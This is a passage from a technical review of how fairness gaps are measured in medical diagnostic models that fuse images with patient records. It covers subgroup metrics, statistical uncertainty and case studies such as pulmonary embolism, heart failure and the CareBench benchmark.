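| Higher threshold for older patients | 50% / 5% | 50% / 5% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Lower threshold for younger patients | 90% / 15% | 90% / 45% | 0 | 30 points | 90% |
| Better image encoder | 92% / 12% | 70% / 6% | 22 points | 22 points | 70% |

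Levelling down looks like a complete success on either gap measure. Worst-group sensitivity stays at 50%, so it doesn't show the older patients' loss either. The better encoder raises sensitivity for everyone but still has a gap of 22 points. Only the separate values for each group distinguish these cases.

Zong and colleagues recommend using the performance gap between groups for rationed resources such as intensive care beds, where giving a bed to one patient denies it to another. For diagnosis, they recommend using the performance of the worst-performing group, which is sensible provided that evaluators also check that no other group has lost sensitivity.

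The equal opportunity difference ignores false alarms. In the third row it is zero, although the model falsely flags 45% of healthy younger patients and 15% of healthy older ones. *Fair-MoE* (2025) abbreviates this measure as EOD, but Roy and colleagues use EOD for the equalized odds difference, so the model in the third row could have an EOD of 0 or 30 points.

Comparing only false positive rates can also mislead, because a model can show almost no gap between groups and still miss many cases. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths in intensive care from patient records without images. Giving some training patients more weight brought the false positive rate close to zero in every group, so the gap almost disappeared. But median sensitivity across ethnic groups fell to between 15% and 45%, while the other versions of the model reached roughly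 70% to 96%.

For a single disease, the underdiagnosis rate is 100% minus sensitivity. On chest radiographs, however, researchers often compute it from a separate output called "no finding". A false positive for that output is a sick patient whom the model labels healthy, so a reader who takes "false positive" to mean a false alarm will misinterpret the result. This version also leaves out sick patients who receive the wrong diagnosis, such as one whose pneumonia the model labels as a fracture.

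Some researchers divide the smallest value by the largest instead of subtracting. Sampath, Mohammad and Ramachandranpillai (2024), in *Fairness at Every Intersection*, do this for sensitivity and accept a ratio of at least 80%. Sensitivities of 98% and 99% give a ratio of 99%, but the rate of missed cases among sick patients is twice as high in the first group as in the second.

ES-AUC, the equity-scaled AUROC, lowers the overall AUROC when the groups' values differ from it. It too can reward levelling down. A model with an AUROC of 0.90 in one group, 0.80 in the other and 0.85 overall has an ES-AUC of 0.85/1.10 = 0.77. A model with 0.78 in both groups and overall has an ES-AUC of 0.78, so it ranks higher although it is worse for both groups.

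ES-AUC can also fall even when AUROC stays the same within every group. In the earlier example of an image score averaged with a record score, AUROC was 0.72 in both groups before and after the builders added the record. Across all 1,600 patients, AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.77, because the record helps rank patients from different groups against each other. Both groups' AUROCs were then 0.05 below the overall value, so ES-AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.70.

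Researchers use at least three formulas for equity-scaled AUC (ES-AUC). *FairEnc* (2026) and *Fair-MoE* add up the groups' deviations from the overall AUC, *Fair Distillation* (2024) averages them, and *FairMedFM* (2024) uses the standard deviation across groups. For four groups with AUROCs of 0.90, 0.86, 0.82 and 0.78 and an overall value of 0.84, the three formulas give 0.72, 0.81 and 0.80, respectively. The summed version tends to fall as the number of groups grows. In *GlaucomaMarker* (2026), one model for detecting glaucoma in retinal images has an ES-AUC of 0.874 by gender but 0.717 by age. Part of that difference could come from the number of age bands.

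### Why the precision-recall curve depends on prevalence

Many papers on rare diseases report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Recall is another word for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. If r is the prevalence in a group,

precision = r × TPR ÷ (r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR)

In the earlier example, the image-only model had a sensitivity of 62.5% and a false positive rate of 37.5% in both groups. Because prevalence is 60% in group A and 30% in group B, precision is 71% in A and 42% in B. AUPRC, which averages precision over all levels of sensitivity, is 0.81 in A and 0.60 in B. The model ranks patients equally well in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.72, so the whole AUPRC gap of 0.21 comes from prevalence.

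McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two areas in a form that shows where prevalence enters. With t running over the scores of the sick patients,

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − r) × average of [FPR(t) ÷ share of all patients scoring above t]

Prevalence affects AUPRC directly through the factor 1 − r and indirectly through the share of patients scoring above t. Because of that share, AUPRC improves most when builders correct errors among high scores, which belong mostly to the group with more disease. In a simulation of two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, McDermott and colleagues repeatedly chose the change that most improved either AUROC or AUPRC. Choosing by AUROC helped both groups, whereas choosing by AUPRC favoured the high-prevalence group and, in the more realistic version of the simulation,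 lowered the other group's AUROC. On four real tabular datasets, the effect was clear only where prevalence differed strongly between groups.

A gap in precision still matters to patients, because a larger share of the alarms in group B are false. But the gap is not evidence that the model reads that group's images less well.

### The gap that chance produces

Even a model that works equally well for two groups will show a gap in a finite test set. One test set for pulmonary embolism contained 54 sick men and 56 sick women. If the true sensitivity is 88% in both, the standard error of the difference is

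√(0.88 × 0.12 × (1/54 + 1/56)) = 0.062

or about 6 percentage points. The average absolute gap is about 0.8 times the standard error, so evaluators should expect a gap of about 5 points when there is no true difference. Only gaps above about 12 points would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 88% and 83%, a study needs about 775 sick patients in each group. The number of healthy patients makes no difference to this calculation.

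A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate is. For proportions such as sensitivity, Sutariya and Petersen use the Wilson interval, which works better in small samples than adding and subtracting two standard errors. If the model finds 48 of the 54 sick men, its estimated sensitivity is 89%, with a 95% interval from 78% to 95%. For AUROC, they use either DeLong's formula or a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws patients at random with replacement and recomputes the measure.

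Evaluators need a confidence interval for the difference between two groups, because comparing the groups' separate intervals by eye is unreliable. *GlaucomaMarker* reports that its subgroup intervals overlap, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. With 55 sick patients per group and a sensitivity near 88%, this happens for gaps between about 12 and 17 percentage points.

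A gap that is not statistically significant may still be real. On synthetic data with known gaps, Roy and colleagues found that the number of significant results was only loosely related to the raw size of the gap, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the test could detect. Reporting this smallest detectable gap helps readers judge whether a non-significant result suggests that any gap is small or whether the test could have missed a large one.

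The expected best-minus-worst gap grows with the number of groups because it compares the luckiest group with the unluckiest. If the same 110 sick patients are divided into five age bands of 22, each with a true sensitivity of 88%, the expected gap rises from 5 points for the two sexes to about 16. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed by proof or simulation that this gap and five related measures are all biased upwards. An evaluator could therefore conclude that a model performs less equally across age bands than across sexes merely because there are more age bands.

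Lum and colleagues propose measuring the variance between groups instead, because its bias has a simple form:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups

Subtracting the last term removes the bias. An ordinary bootstrap brings it back, because resampling adds more random variation to what is already in the data. In simulations with 100 groups and no true differences, ordinary 95% intervals for the variance never contained the true value of zero. After a further correction for the resampling, more than 99% of the intervals did. For a model that predicts income from census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in sensitivity between race and age groups, while the corrected intervals were compatible with no difference.

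Lotfinia and colleagues keep the best-minus-worst gap but compare it with the gap that chance would produce. They resample the data 1,000 times. Each time, they subtract every group's original value from its new one, which leaves only random variation, and calculate the chance gap as the largest of these differences minus the smallest. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the chance gap is at least as large as the observed gap, with a small adjustment.

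### Several images of one patient

This calculation is valid only if the evaluators resample patients and keep all of a patient's images together. Suppose a group has 50 patients with four images each, and the model always gives the same answer for all four images of a patient. The 200 images then contain no more information about the model's error rate than 50 images from different patients would, and the true standard error is twice the one calculated by treating all 200 as independent.

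Lotfinia and colleagues measured the effect of treating images from the same patient as independent. They shuffled the recorded race among patients, so that any gap between the shuffled groups was due to chance. A valid test should then give a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time. When they treated every image as independent, the p-value fell below 0.05 in 52% of tests for false positive rate, 21% for sensitivity and 13% for AUROC. When they resampled whole patients, the shares were between 5% and 7%. Significant gaps in studies that treat images as independent may therefore be due to chance, especially gaps in false positive rates.

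### Many comparisons and small intersections

If evaluators run 20 independent tests on groups that do not differ, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.0025 to count as significant. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies this correction when comparing each group with all other patients. Sutariya and Petersen use a somewhat less strict variant called Holm–Bonferroni. Lotfinia and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. This method detects more true gaps but also reports more false ones.

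The choice of comparison group matters most for intersectional groups, which combine several attributes, such as older Black women. Comparing every pair of these groups would require a very large number of tests. Sutariya and Petersen instead compare each group with patients who differ from it on every attribute. For example, they would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 and over. This keeps the number of tests low, but a significant difference could be due to age, sex or their combination, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

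Examining one attribute at a time can miss gaps between groups defined by several attributes. In the intensive care study by Al Noman and colleagues, sensitivity for Black patients was 0.805. Among Black women, it was 0.944 for those insured by Medicare, the US programme mainly for people over 65, and 0.400 for those in the category "other insurance". But the 0.400 figure is based on five deaths, of which the model predicted two, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.77. Although the test set had 4,400 stays and 494 deaths, the median number of deaths across the 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance was five.

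Riley, Snell and colleagues cite a rule of thumb in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (2024) of at least 100 patients with the disease and 100 without it for estimating AUROC, and 200 of each for a calibration curve, but they prefer to calculate the sample size for the specific model and setting. *powerROC* (2025) recommends a 95% confidence interval for AUROC no wider than 0.1. By a standard formula, a group with an AUROC of 0.85 and a prevalence of 10% needs roughly 95 patients with the disease and 855 without it to reach that width.

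These numbers quickly become impractical. In the kidney injury data used in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, 8% of patients were Black, so a random sample of 511 would include only about 40 Black patients. If half of the Black patients are women and a quarter of those women are over 75, older Black women make up 1% of the sample. With a disease prevalence of 10%, a test set needs 100,000 patients to include 100 older Black women with the disease. Even a single attribute can leave too few cases. In *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) left race out of their analysis of an eye disease because the Black group was too small, with only 25 of its 2,252 photographs showing the disease.

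*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) explains why no choice of test solves the problem of very small groups. Such a group almost never provides enough data to overturn the evaluators' starting presumption, whether they presume that the model is fair or that it is unfair. Leaving small groups out hides how the model performs for the patients about whom least is known.

Statistical methods can make estimates for small groups more precise by combining each group's own result with a prediction based on the other groups. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) tested one such method, empirical Bayes, on eight tasks with tabular data from outside medicine, and in six of them it was at least as precise as the alternatives. But the combined estimate moves towards the prediction, so it can understate a problem that affects only one small group.

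### Repeating the test at another hospital

A gap found at one hospital may come from its scanners, its patients or the way its doctors record diagnoses. Zong and colleagues therefore take the model chosen at one site and test it unchanged on data from another. If the gap widens there, repeating the test with a new threshold fitted to local validation patients can help find the cause. If the gap then disappears, this suggests a shift in scores. Changing the threshold would not remove a gap in AUROC.

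Subgroup results should be calculated separately for each hospital, because pooling can confuse differences between patient groups with differences between hospitals. In Lotfinia and colleagues' test data, all 552 Hispanic or Latino patients came from one hospital, and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from another. A gap between these two groups in the pooled data could therefore be a difference between the hospitals.

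### Comparisons that isolate a design choice

A 12-point gap between men and women in a fused model may not be caused by fusion, because an image-only model might have the same gap. Evaluators can compare the fused model with an image-only model to estimate the effect of adding the record, and with a record-only model to estimate the effect of adding the image. The models should have the same encoders, training patients and selection rule wherever possible.

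Evaluators also need to test all three models on the same patients. Aziz and colleagues warn that an apparent benefit of fusion may reflect differences between patients who have every input and those who don't. In intensive care, for example, patients with a radiograph may be sicker than those without one. If evaluators tested the record-only model on everyone and the fused model only on patients with radiographs, they could not tell how much of the difference in performance came from the image and how much came from testing different patients.

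Using the same patients also makes the comparison more precise. If each group has 55 sick patients and the two models disagree about five of them, the change in the gap must exceed about 11 points to be significant, compared with about 17 if each model were tested on different patients. The evaluators can compute this threshold by repeatedly drawing a random set of patients and calculating both models' gaps on that same set.

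*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) describes a sign-flip test that evaluators can use to check whether sensitivity in one group changed between an old model and a new one. Each sick patient in the group counts as +1 if only the new model detects the disease, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. If the models are equally good, each nonzero score is equally likely to be positive or negative, so flipping the signs at random many times shows how large a difference chance would produce.

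The same logic applies when comparing a compressed model with the full model it came from. The compressed model may produce higher or lower scores overall, so the choice of threshold affects the comparison. If evaluators set each model's threshold to give the same sensitivity on validation data, they can see whether compression has made it harder to tell sick from healthy patients in some groups. Keeping the full model's threshold shows what would happen in a clinic that installed the compressed model and changed nothing else.

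Training also involves chance. The starting weights and the order of the training cases are random, and a number called the seed determines both. Evaluators should train each design with several seeds and compare versions that share a seed. A pruned or quantized model should start from the same trained weights as the full model. Testing three seeds on the same 55 sick patients still gives a sample of 55 sick patients, not 165, so *GlaucomaMarker* averages the results of its three seeds within each resample of patients.

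## Paired experiments with and without the patient record

In a paired experiment, researchers test an image-only model and one that also uses the patient record on the same patients. Few teams have published subgroup results from such experiments. Nawaz and colleagues point out that most studies of multimodal diagnosis report only overall performance. Most of the exceptions have small test sets.

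### Pulmonary embolism

In *RadFusion*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2021) carried out what they describe as the first fairness evaluation of a multimodal medical model. They collected 1,837 chest CT scans from Stanford's medical centre, along with each patient's records for the year before the scan. The records covered age, sex, race, smoking, vital signs, 641 medications, 22 laboratory tests and 141 groups of diagnoses. A 77-layer convolutional network processed the scans and a regression model processed the records. The fused model averaged their probabilities.

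The test set had 190 patients, 110 of them with an embolism. AUROC was 0.796 for the image model, 0.922 for the record model and 0.946 for the average. Zhou and colleagues chose thresholds that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients the model does not flag) on validation patients. They then compared sensitivity between groups.

| Sensitivity gap | Image only | Record only | Fused |
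|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.052 | 0.116 | 0.059 |
| White patients and all others | 0.158 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| Over 80 and up to 80 | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.015 |

Whether fusion narrowed the gaps depends on the baseline. Compared with the image model, the fused model has a much smaller race gap (about 3 points, down from 16) and a slightly larger sex gap. Compared with the record model, it has about half the sex gap but more than three times the race gap (about 3 points, up from 1). Only the age gap is smaller than with either input alone. Zhou and colleagues stress that no gap in the fused model exceeds 6 points, but also say that fusion did not consistently improve fairness.

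Chance could account for any of these gaps. Of the 110 patients with an embolism, 79 were White and 31 were not, so even the largest gap, 0.158, has a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.36. If the fused model had missed one more embolism among the 31 non-White patients, its sensitivity for that group would have dropped by 3.2 percentage points and its race gap would have disappeared.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison without the 28 patients whose only clots were in small outer branches of the lung arteries, since doctors often leave such clots untreated. The effect of fusion reversed in three of the six comparisons. Fusion narrowed the sex gap relative to the image model (from 0.100 to 0.008) and the race gap relative to the record model (from 0.076 to 0.017), but it widened the age gap relative to the record model (from 0.006 to 0.023). A different threshold probably explains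 part of this, because the fused model's false positive rate rose from 10% to 16% even though both tests included the same 80 healthy patients.

The evidence that the fused model detected more embolisms is much stronger. In the full test set, its sensitivity in each of the six groups was 23 to 35 points higher than with the image alone and 5 to 11 points higher than with the record alone. Compared with the image model, it had fewer false positives among the 37 healthy men (3 instead of 9) but more among the 43 healthy women (5 instead of 2). A shift in scores alone could not explain the men's results, because their sensitivity rose while their false positive rate fell.

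### Two types of heart failure

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs*, trained models to distinguish two types of heart failure that need different treatment. The left ventricle pumps out less than 40% of its blood with each beat in the reduced type (HFrEF) and at least 50% in the preserved type (HFpEF). Doctors normally distinguish them with an ultrasound scan of the heart, which is harder to get in rural or poorly funded hospitals. Shu and colleagues used 3,853 radiographs from the MIMIC databases, one per hospital admission, and included only patients with visible fluid in the lungs. They used diagnosis codes as labels and did not confirm them with ultrasound measurements.

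The image model was DenseNet121, a convolutional network, trained on randomly rotated, shifted and rescaled versions of the radiographs. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted the type of heart failure from age, sex, race and other illnesses. The fused model averaged the two models' probabilities and used a threshold of 0.5 for all patients. Shu and colleagues trained the image model with five random seeds and calculated 95% intervals by resampling the test set of 347 admissions.

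| | Image only | Fused | Fused, without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all | 0.654 (0.594–0.712) | 0.758 (0.708–0.806) | 0.694 (0.637–0.746) |
| AUROC, Black patients (50) | 0.777 (0.635–0.886) | 0.712 (0.557–0.843) | 0.740 (0.596–0.869) |
| AUROC, White patients (243) | 0.647 (0.579–0.717) | 0.736 (0.673–0.796) | 0.682 (0.617–0.747) |
| AUROC, under 65 (109) | 0.737 (0.631–0.819) | 0.849 (0.772–0.917) | 0.782 (0.687–0.862) |
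| AUROC, 65 to 80 (124) | 0.574 (0.466–0.671) | 0.656 (0.551–0.751) | 0.579 (0.476–0.678) |
| AUROC, over 80 (114) | 0.654 (0.551–0.746) | 0.769 (0.681–0.853) | 0.733 (0.636–0.813) |
| Sensitivity, women (195) | 0.867 (0.804–0.921) | 0.938 (0.891–0.974) | 0.992 (0.975–1.000) |
| Sensitivity, men (152) | 0.627 (0.500–0.742) | 0.672 (0.548–0.781) | 0.606 (0.478–0.723) |

Adding the record raised overall AUROC by 0.104, a gain too large to attribute to chance. The AUROC gap between Black and White patients narrowed from 0.130 to 0.024, partly because the model became less accurate for Black patients. Their AUROC had been higher, but it fell by 0.065 while that of White patients rose by 0.089, leaving Black patients slightly behind. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, also worsened slightly for Black patients (from 0.203 to 0.210)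 and improved for White patients (from 0.230 to 0.206).

Neither the loss nor the narrower gap is certain, because the data include only 50 admissions of Black patients. The published intervals imply that the gap before fusion was between about −0.01 and 0.27. After fusion, the true difference could range from a lead of 0.13 for Black patients to a lead of 0.18 for White patients. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.06 in groups of this size. If the Black patients in the test set had the same mix of the two types as the whole cohort, about 17 of the 50 had the reduced type. Moving one of those 17 from the bottom of the ranking to the top could change AUROC by 0.06, nearly as much as the observed loss.

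The intervals may also be slightly too narrow. Shu and colleagues kept each patient's admissions in one part of the data, but they resampled admissions instead of patients, and some patients may have had several.

By contrast, fusion widened the AUROC gap between patients under 65 and those aged 65 to 80 from 0.163 to 0.193, although AUROC rose in both groups and in patients over 80. In Shu and colleagues' tables, the largest demographic gap for every model is between age groups, and fusion widened it, yet they report in their abstract that fusion cut the largest demographic gap in AUROC by up to 83%. Based on the intervals, the fused model almost certainly has an age gap, probably between 0.07 and 0.32, but the increase of 0.030 could easily be due to chance.

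The fused model had a similar AUROC for women (0.730) and men (0.724), but its errors differed greatly by sex. Sensitivity, which here appears to be the share of patients with the preserved type whom the model labels correctly, was 0.938 among women and 0.672 among men. This gap of 0.266 (plausible range 0.14 to 0.39) was slightly larger than the image model's gap of 0.240. The fused model recognised the reduced type in only 41% of the women who had it, compared with 67% of the men, so most women with this type could be considered for the wrong treatment.

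This pattern fits a shift in scores between women and men. In the whole cohort, 70% of women had the preserved type, compared with 47% of men, so a random forest given a patient's sex will tend to give women higher scores for that type. The image model already had much of this imbalance without sex as an input, perhaps because sex can be inferred from radiographs. Separate thresholds for men and women could even out these errors, but not the age gap in AUROC.

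Shu and colleagues' tables contain no results for the random forest alone, so readers cannot compare the fused model with a model that uses only the record. In the pulmonary embolism study, that comparison changed the conclusion.

### Race as an input

Shu and colleagues also refitted the random forest without race. Overall AUROC fell from 0.758 to 0.694, and the gap between Black and White patients grew from 0.024 to 0.058. They conclude that race contributed both to accuracy and to a narrower gap. But AUROC for Black patients rose from 0.712 to 0.740. The gap grew because AUROC for White patients fell from 0.736 to 0.682, which put Black patients ahead again. Someone who looked only at the gap would think that removing race had harmed Black patients. With 50 admissions, the slight improvement for Black patients is no more certain than the earlier loss.

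Removing race had a larger effect on the difference in performance between the sexes. The gap in sensitivity grew from 0.266 to 0.386, and the model labelled almost every woman as having the preserved type. It recognised only 22% of women with the reduced type, although the interval is 3% to 90%. The test set probably contained about 60 such women, and sampling error in a group of that size would give an interval only about 20 percentage points wide. The remaining width probably comes from training runs that placed women's scores on different sides of the threshold.

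Race seems too weakly related to the type of heart failure to explain the whole fall in AUROC. The preserved type accounted for 66% of Black patients and 58% of White patients. The race column also has the same value for every White patient, so it cannot by itself rank one above another. The forest may have learned different rules for different racial groups, which would change the ranking within each group. Part of the difference may also come from chance in refitting the forest. Fitting it many times, with and without race, would show how much.

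Shu and colleagues suggest that race is a proxy for social conditions, clinical factors and access to care that the other columns do not record. They warn that using race can build existing inequities into the model, and they recommend looking for variables more directly linked to the disease.

In a larger experiment that added only race to the image, Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Positive-Sum Fairness*, trained DenseNet121 models on 237,972 frontal chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR and tested them on 3,403. One model used the image alone. For another, they passed the patient's self-reported race through a small layer, joined the result to the image features and trained the whole network together. They examined lung lesions, pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Adding race raised overall AUROC and widened the gaps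 between racial groups.

Belhadj and colleagues argue that a wider gap is acceptable if no group loses. Their criterion looks at the group that benefits least:

smallest gain = min over groups of (AUROC of the new model − AUROC of the old model)

For lung lesions, every racial group did better when race was added, since even the smallest gain was positive, but the gap grew. Belhadj and colleagues also trained a model to discard racial information from the image. For lung lesions, this narrowed the gap but lowered AUROC in at least one group. They included any group with at least five patients who had the finding and five who did not, which is far too few for a reliable AUROC. The smallest gain is especially sensitive to this, because a chance low result in a single group can determine it.

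By this criterion, the heart failure model fails for race, with a smallest gain of −0.065, and passes for age, with a smallest gain of 0.082. Judging by gap size alone would reverse both results. In the pulmonary embolism study, the same calculation using sensitivity gives positive values against both baselines, although healthy women received more false alarms. Belhadj and colleagues caution that the criterion can favour large groups over those with the greatest need, and recommend using it alongside other measures.

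### The same models at a second hospital

A patient record may become less useful when a model moves to a new hospital. In *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues trained models on patients with acute respiratory failure from a Michigan Medicine cohort of 1,618. They tested the models unchanged on 1,774 patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the source of the MIMIC databases. The combined model joined features from a frozen image encoder with 326 columns of vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data. The table gives the median AUROC of five training runs at each hospital. In this comparison, the labels at both hospitals came from diagnosis codes and medications.

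| | Image only, Michigan / Boston | Record only, Michigan / Boston | Combined, Michigan / Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.66 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.65 |
| Heart failure | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.82 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.86 |

For pneumonia, adding the record raised the image model's AUROC by 0.04 in Michigan but only 0.01 in Boston, so the gap between the hospitals grew from 0.03 to 0.06. For the other two diseases, the gap shrank slightly. The combined model was at least as good as the image model for every disease at both hospitals, but the gain for pneumonia in Boston was no larger than the variation between training runs.

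One possible reason is that the record reflects doctors' habits as well as patients' health. Jabbour and colleagues explicitly marked missing laboratory values, because whether a doctor ordered a test can indicate how strongly the doctor suspected a disease. If doctors in Boston order the same test under different circumstances, the patterns the model learned in Michigan will be less reliable there. The patient populations also differed. In Michigan, 84% of patients were White, compared with 51% in Boston, where another 41% were of other or unknown race.

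### Skin lesions and eye disease

Patient data can also change the image model's weights. Xu and colleagues did this with HyperAdapt, in which a small network turns a patient's attributes into adjustments to a frozen image model. They compared it with an image-only model and with other methods, including DAFT, the feature modulation method described in the first section. They used three datasets. PAD-UFES-20 contains 2,298 smartphone photographs of skin lesions with detailed patient data. Fitzpatrick-17k contains 16,577 skin lesion images labelled with the patient's skin type. ODIR-5k contains retinal photographs from 5,000 patients, with their age and sex.

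On PAD-UFES-20, adding patient information improved accuracy with HyperAdapt but slightly reduced it with DAFT. With a ResNet-50 encoder, accuracy was 0.661 for the image alone, 0.654 for DAFT and 0.726 for HyperAdapt. With a Swin-T encoder, the values were 0.754, 0.733 and 0.763. On Fitzpatrick-17k, both methods improved accuracy with ResNet-50, from 0.522 for the image alone to 0.537 for DAFT and 0.563 for HyperAdapt. The differences were smaller on the retinal photographs, where accuracy with ResNet-50 was 0.650 for the image alone, 0.663 for DAFT and 0.669 for HyperAdapt.

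Compared with the image-only model, HyperAdapt reduced the equal opportunity difference by 34.6% on PAD-UFES-20, 33.3% on Fitzpatrick-17k and 17.7% on the retinal photographs. The equalized odds difference fell by 33.4%, 9.0% and 21.9%, respectively. Xu and colleagues averaged three training runs and reported no confidence intervals. They gave only relative reductions, so a reduction of a third could mean a fall from 15 points to 10 or from 3 to 2. HyperAdapt also adds about 2.5 million parameters to the image model. A control version that received another patient's attributes would show how much of the benefit comes from the attributes rather than the added parameters.

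The choice of baseline matters for eye disease even when both inputs are images. *A Novel Multimodal Implementation of a Foundation Artificial Intelligence Model* combined photographs of the optic nerve with optical coherence tomography, a cross-sectional scan of the retina, to detect glaucoma. AUROC was 0.96 among Black patients and 0.92 among White patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both groups, the combined model significantly outperformed photographs alone but not scans alone. The experiment used no patient records, so it does not measure the effect of adding them.

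PAD-UFES-20 is a weak basis for comparing subgroups. According to *PRIMA* (2026), sex is missing for 37.65% of the dataset's 1,891 lesions. Skin type and history of cancer are missing at exactly the same rate, which suggests that the same patients lack all three. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) excludes 804 of the 2,298 photographs because they have no sex label. Also requiring a biopsy result leaves 1,179. HyperAdapt can still make predictions for patients with missing attributes because it treats "missing" as a separate category, but evaluators can't include patients with no recorded sex in a comparison of men and women.

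Raumanns and colleagues also found that image-only models worked best for younger patients regardless of the mix of ages in the training data. An age gap in a skin-lesion model that combines images with patient records may therefore exist even without the records, and checking this requires an image-only baseline.

The dataset also contains very few melanomas, the most dangerous of its six types of lesion. *Masked Privileged-Information Distillation for Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification Under Missing Clinical Metadata* (2026) had only eight in its test set of 343 photographs. If four came from women, missing one more would lower the model's sensitivity for women by 25 points. That paper kept each patient's photographs together when splitting the dataset, whereas earlier studies often split it by photograph. Xu and colleagues give only the ratio of their split, 6:2:2.

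## Benchmarks that compare many ways of combining the data

Each paired experiment tested only one or a few fusion designs, so an unusual gap could come from the particular design. In a benchmark, researchers train many designs on the same patients and compare them with the same measures. Yin and colleagues built CareBench, a benchmark based on the MIMIC databases. It compares 14 fusion methods with three models that use a single input and measures differences between racial groups. They describe an earlier benchmark, MedMod, as the closest to theirs, but say it did not systematically examine subgroups or missing inputs.

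### Fourteen fusion methods on the same patients

All the data come from one Boston hospital. Yin and colleagues started with 73,181 intensive care stays and excluded, among others, planned admissions, repeat stays and stays shorter than 48 hours. Of the remaining 26,947 stays, 7,149 had a chest radiograph taken between 24 hours before and 48 hours after admission to intensive care. The models had to recognise 25 diagnoses and predict both death in hospital and how much longer the patient would stay.

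The patient records in CareBench contain hourly measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and urine output, with extra columns that mark missing values. The listed inputs don't include age, sex or race, so a race column cannot explain any performance gap. The two record-only models are an LSTM, which processes the hours in sequence, and a Transformer, which can relate any hour to any other. The image-only model is a ResNet-50. The simplest fusion method, which Yin and colleagues call late fusion, joins the features of the Transformer and the ResNet-50 and trains the whole network together.

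The table shows results for the 25 diagnoses. F1 combines precision and sensitivity at one threshold.

| | AUPRC, stays with a radiograph | F1, stays with a radiograph | AUPRC, all stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only (Transformer) | 0.472 | 0.340 | 0.479 |
| Image only (ResNet-50) | 0.400 | 0.269 | 0.280 |
| Late fusion of features | 0.489 | 0.298 | 0.485 |
| DAFT | 0.480 | 0.275 | 0.475 |
| DrFuse | 0.493 | 0.376 | 0.484 |
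| AUG | 0.493 | 0.295 | 0.487 |
| InfoReg | 0.495 | 0.376 | 0.488 |

For stays with a radiograph, the best fused model, InfoReg, raised AUPRC by 0.023 over the Transformer, while simple late fusion raised it by 0.017. Eight of the 14 fusion methods were significantly better than the Transformer, three had a lower AUPRC, and one equalled it.

The benefit of fusion varied by disease. For conduction disorders (faults in the heart's electrical system), AUPRC was 0.508 for the Transformer, 0.648 for the radiograph alone and 0.694 for InfoReg. The image may have been so useful because pacemakers show up clearly on radiographs. For diabetes with complications, InfoReg did worse than the Transformer (0.586 compared with 0.601). A patient group's gain from fusion therefore depends partly on which diseases its members have.

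### Larger gaps between racial groups

Yin and colleagues compared racial groups using only stays with a radiograph, and calculated each gap as the best group's value minus the worst group's. For the 25 diagnoses, all 14 fused models had a larger AUPRC gap than the Transformer. Four of them (DrFuse, ShaSpec, SMIL and InfoReg) also had larger gaps in sensitivity, false positive rate and calibration. Yin and colleagues conclude that fusion does not inherently improve fairness and may sometimes worsen disparities.

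The 14 results all point in the same direction, but they are weaker evidence than 14 independent tests would be, because the models share the same test patients and the same baseline. If the Transformer happened to have an unusually small gap in this test set, every comparison with it would show an increase. Yin and colleagues present the gaps in a chart. In the text, they report significance tests for the differences in accuracy, but no significance tests or confidence intervals for the gaps.

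In its text, CareBench compares the fused models' gaps only with the Transformer's, not with the image-only model's. The choice of baseline matters because in the pulmonary embolism study, fusion narrowed the race gap relative to the image model but widened it relative to the record model. CareBench's main finding therefore doesn't show how the gaps would change if a hospital added patient records to an image-only model it already uses.

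Disease prevalence probably accounts for part of the AUPRC gaps, because AUPRC is higher in groups where a disease is more common. Prevalence alone cannot explain why the gap grew, because it is the same for every model tested on the same patients, but it can cause the gap to widen when a model improves equally for everyone. Suppose a disease affects 4% of one group and 2% of another, and a model's AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.75 in both. If the ROC curve has the form TPR = FPRᵏ, the AUPRC gap grows from 0.054 to 0.075. With prevalences of 20% and 10%, the same improvement narrows the gap from 0.147 to 0.137.

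Most of the 25 diagnoses seem too common for this to explain much of the increase. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence. Across all stays, the image-only model was close to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.565 and an AUPRC of 0.280, so the average prevalence is probably well above 10%. AUROC gaps would have shown more directly whether fusion made ranking accuracy less equal across subgroups, but Yin and colleagues compared AUPRC, sensitivity, false positive rate and calibration instead.

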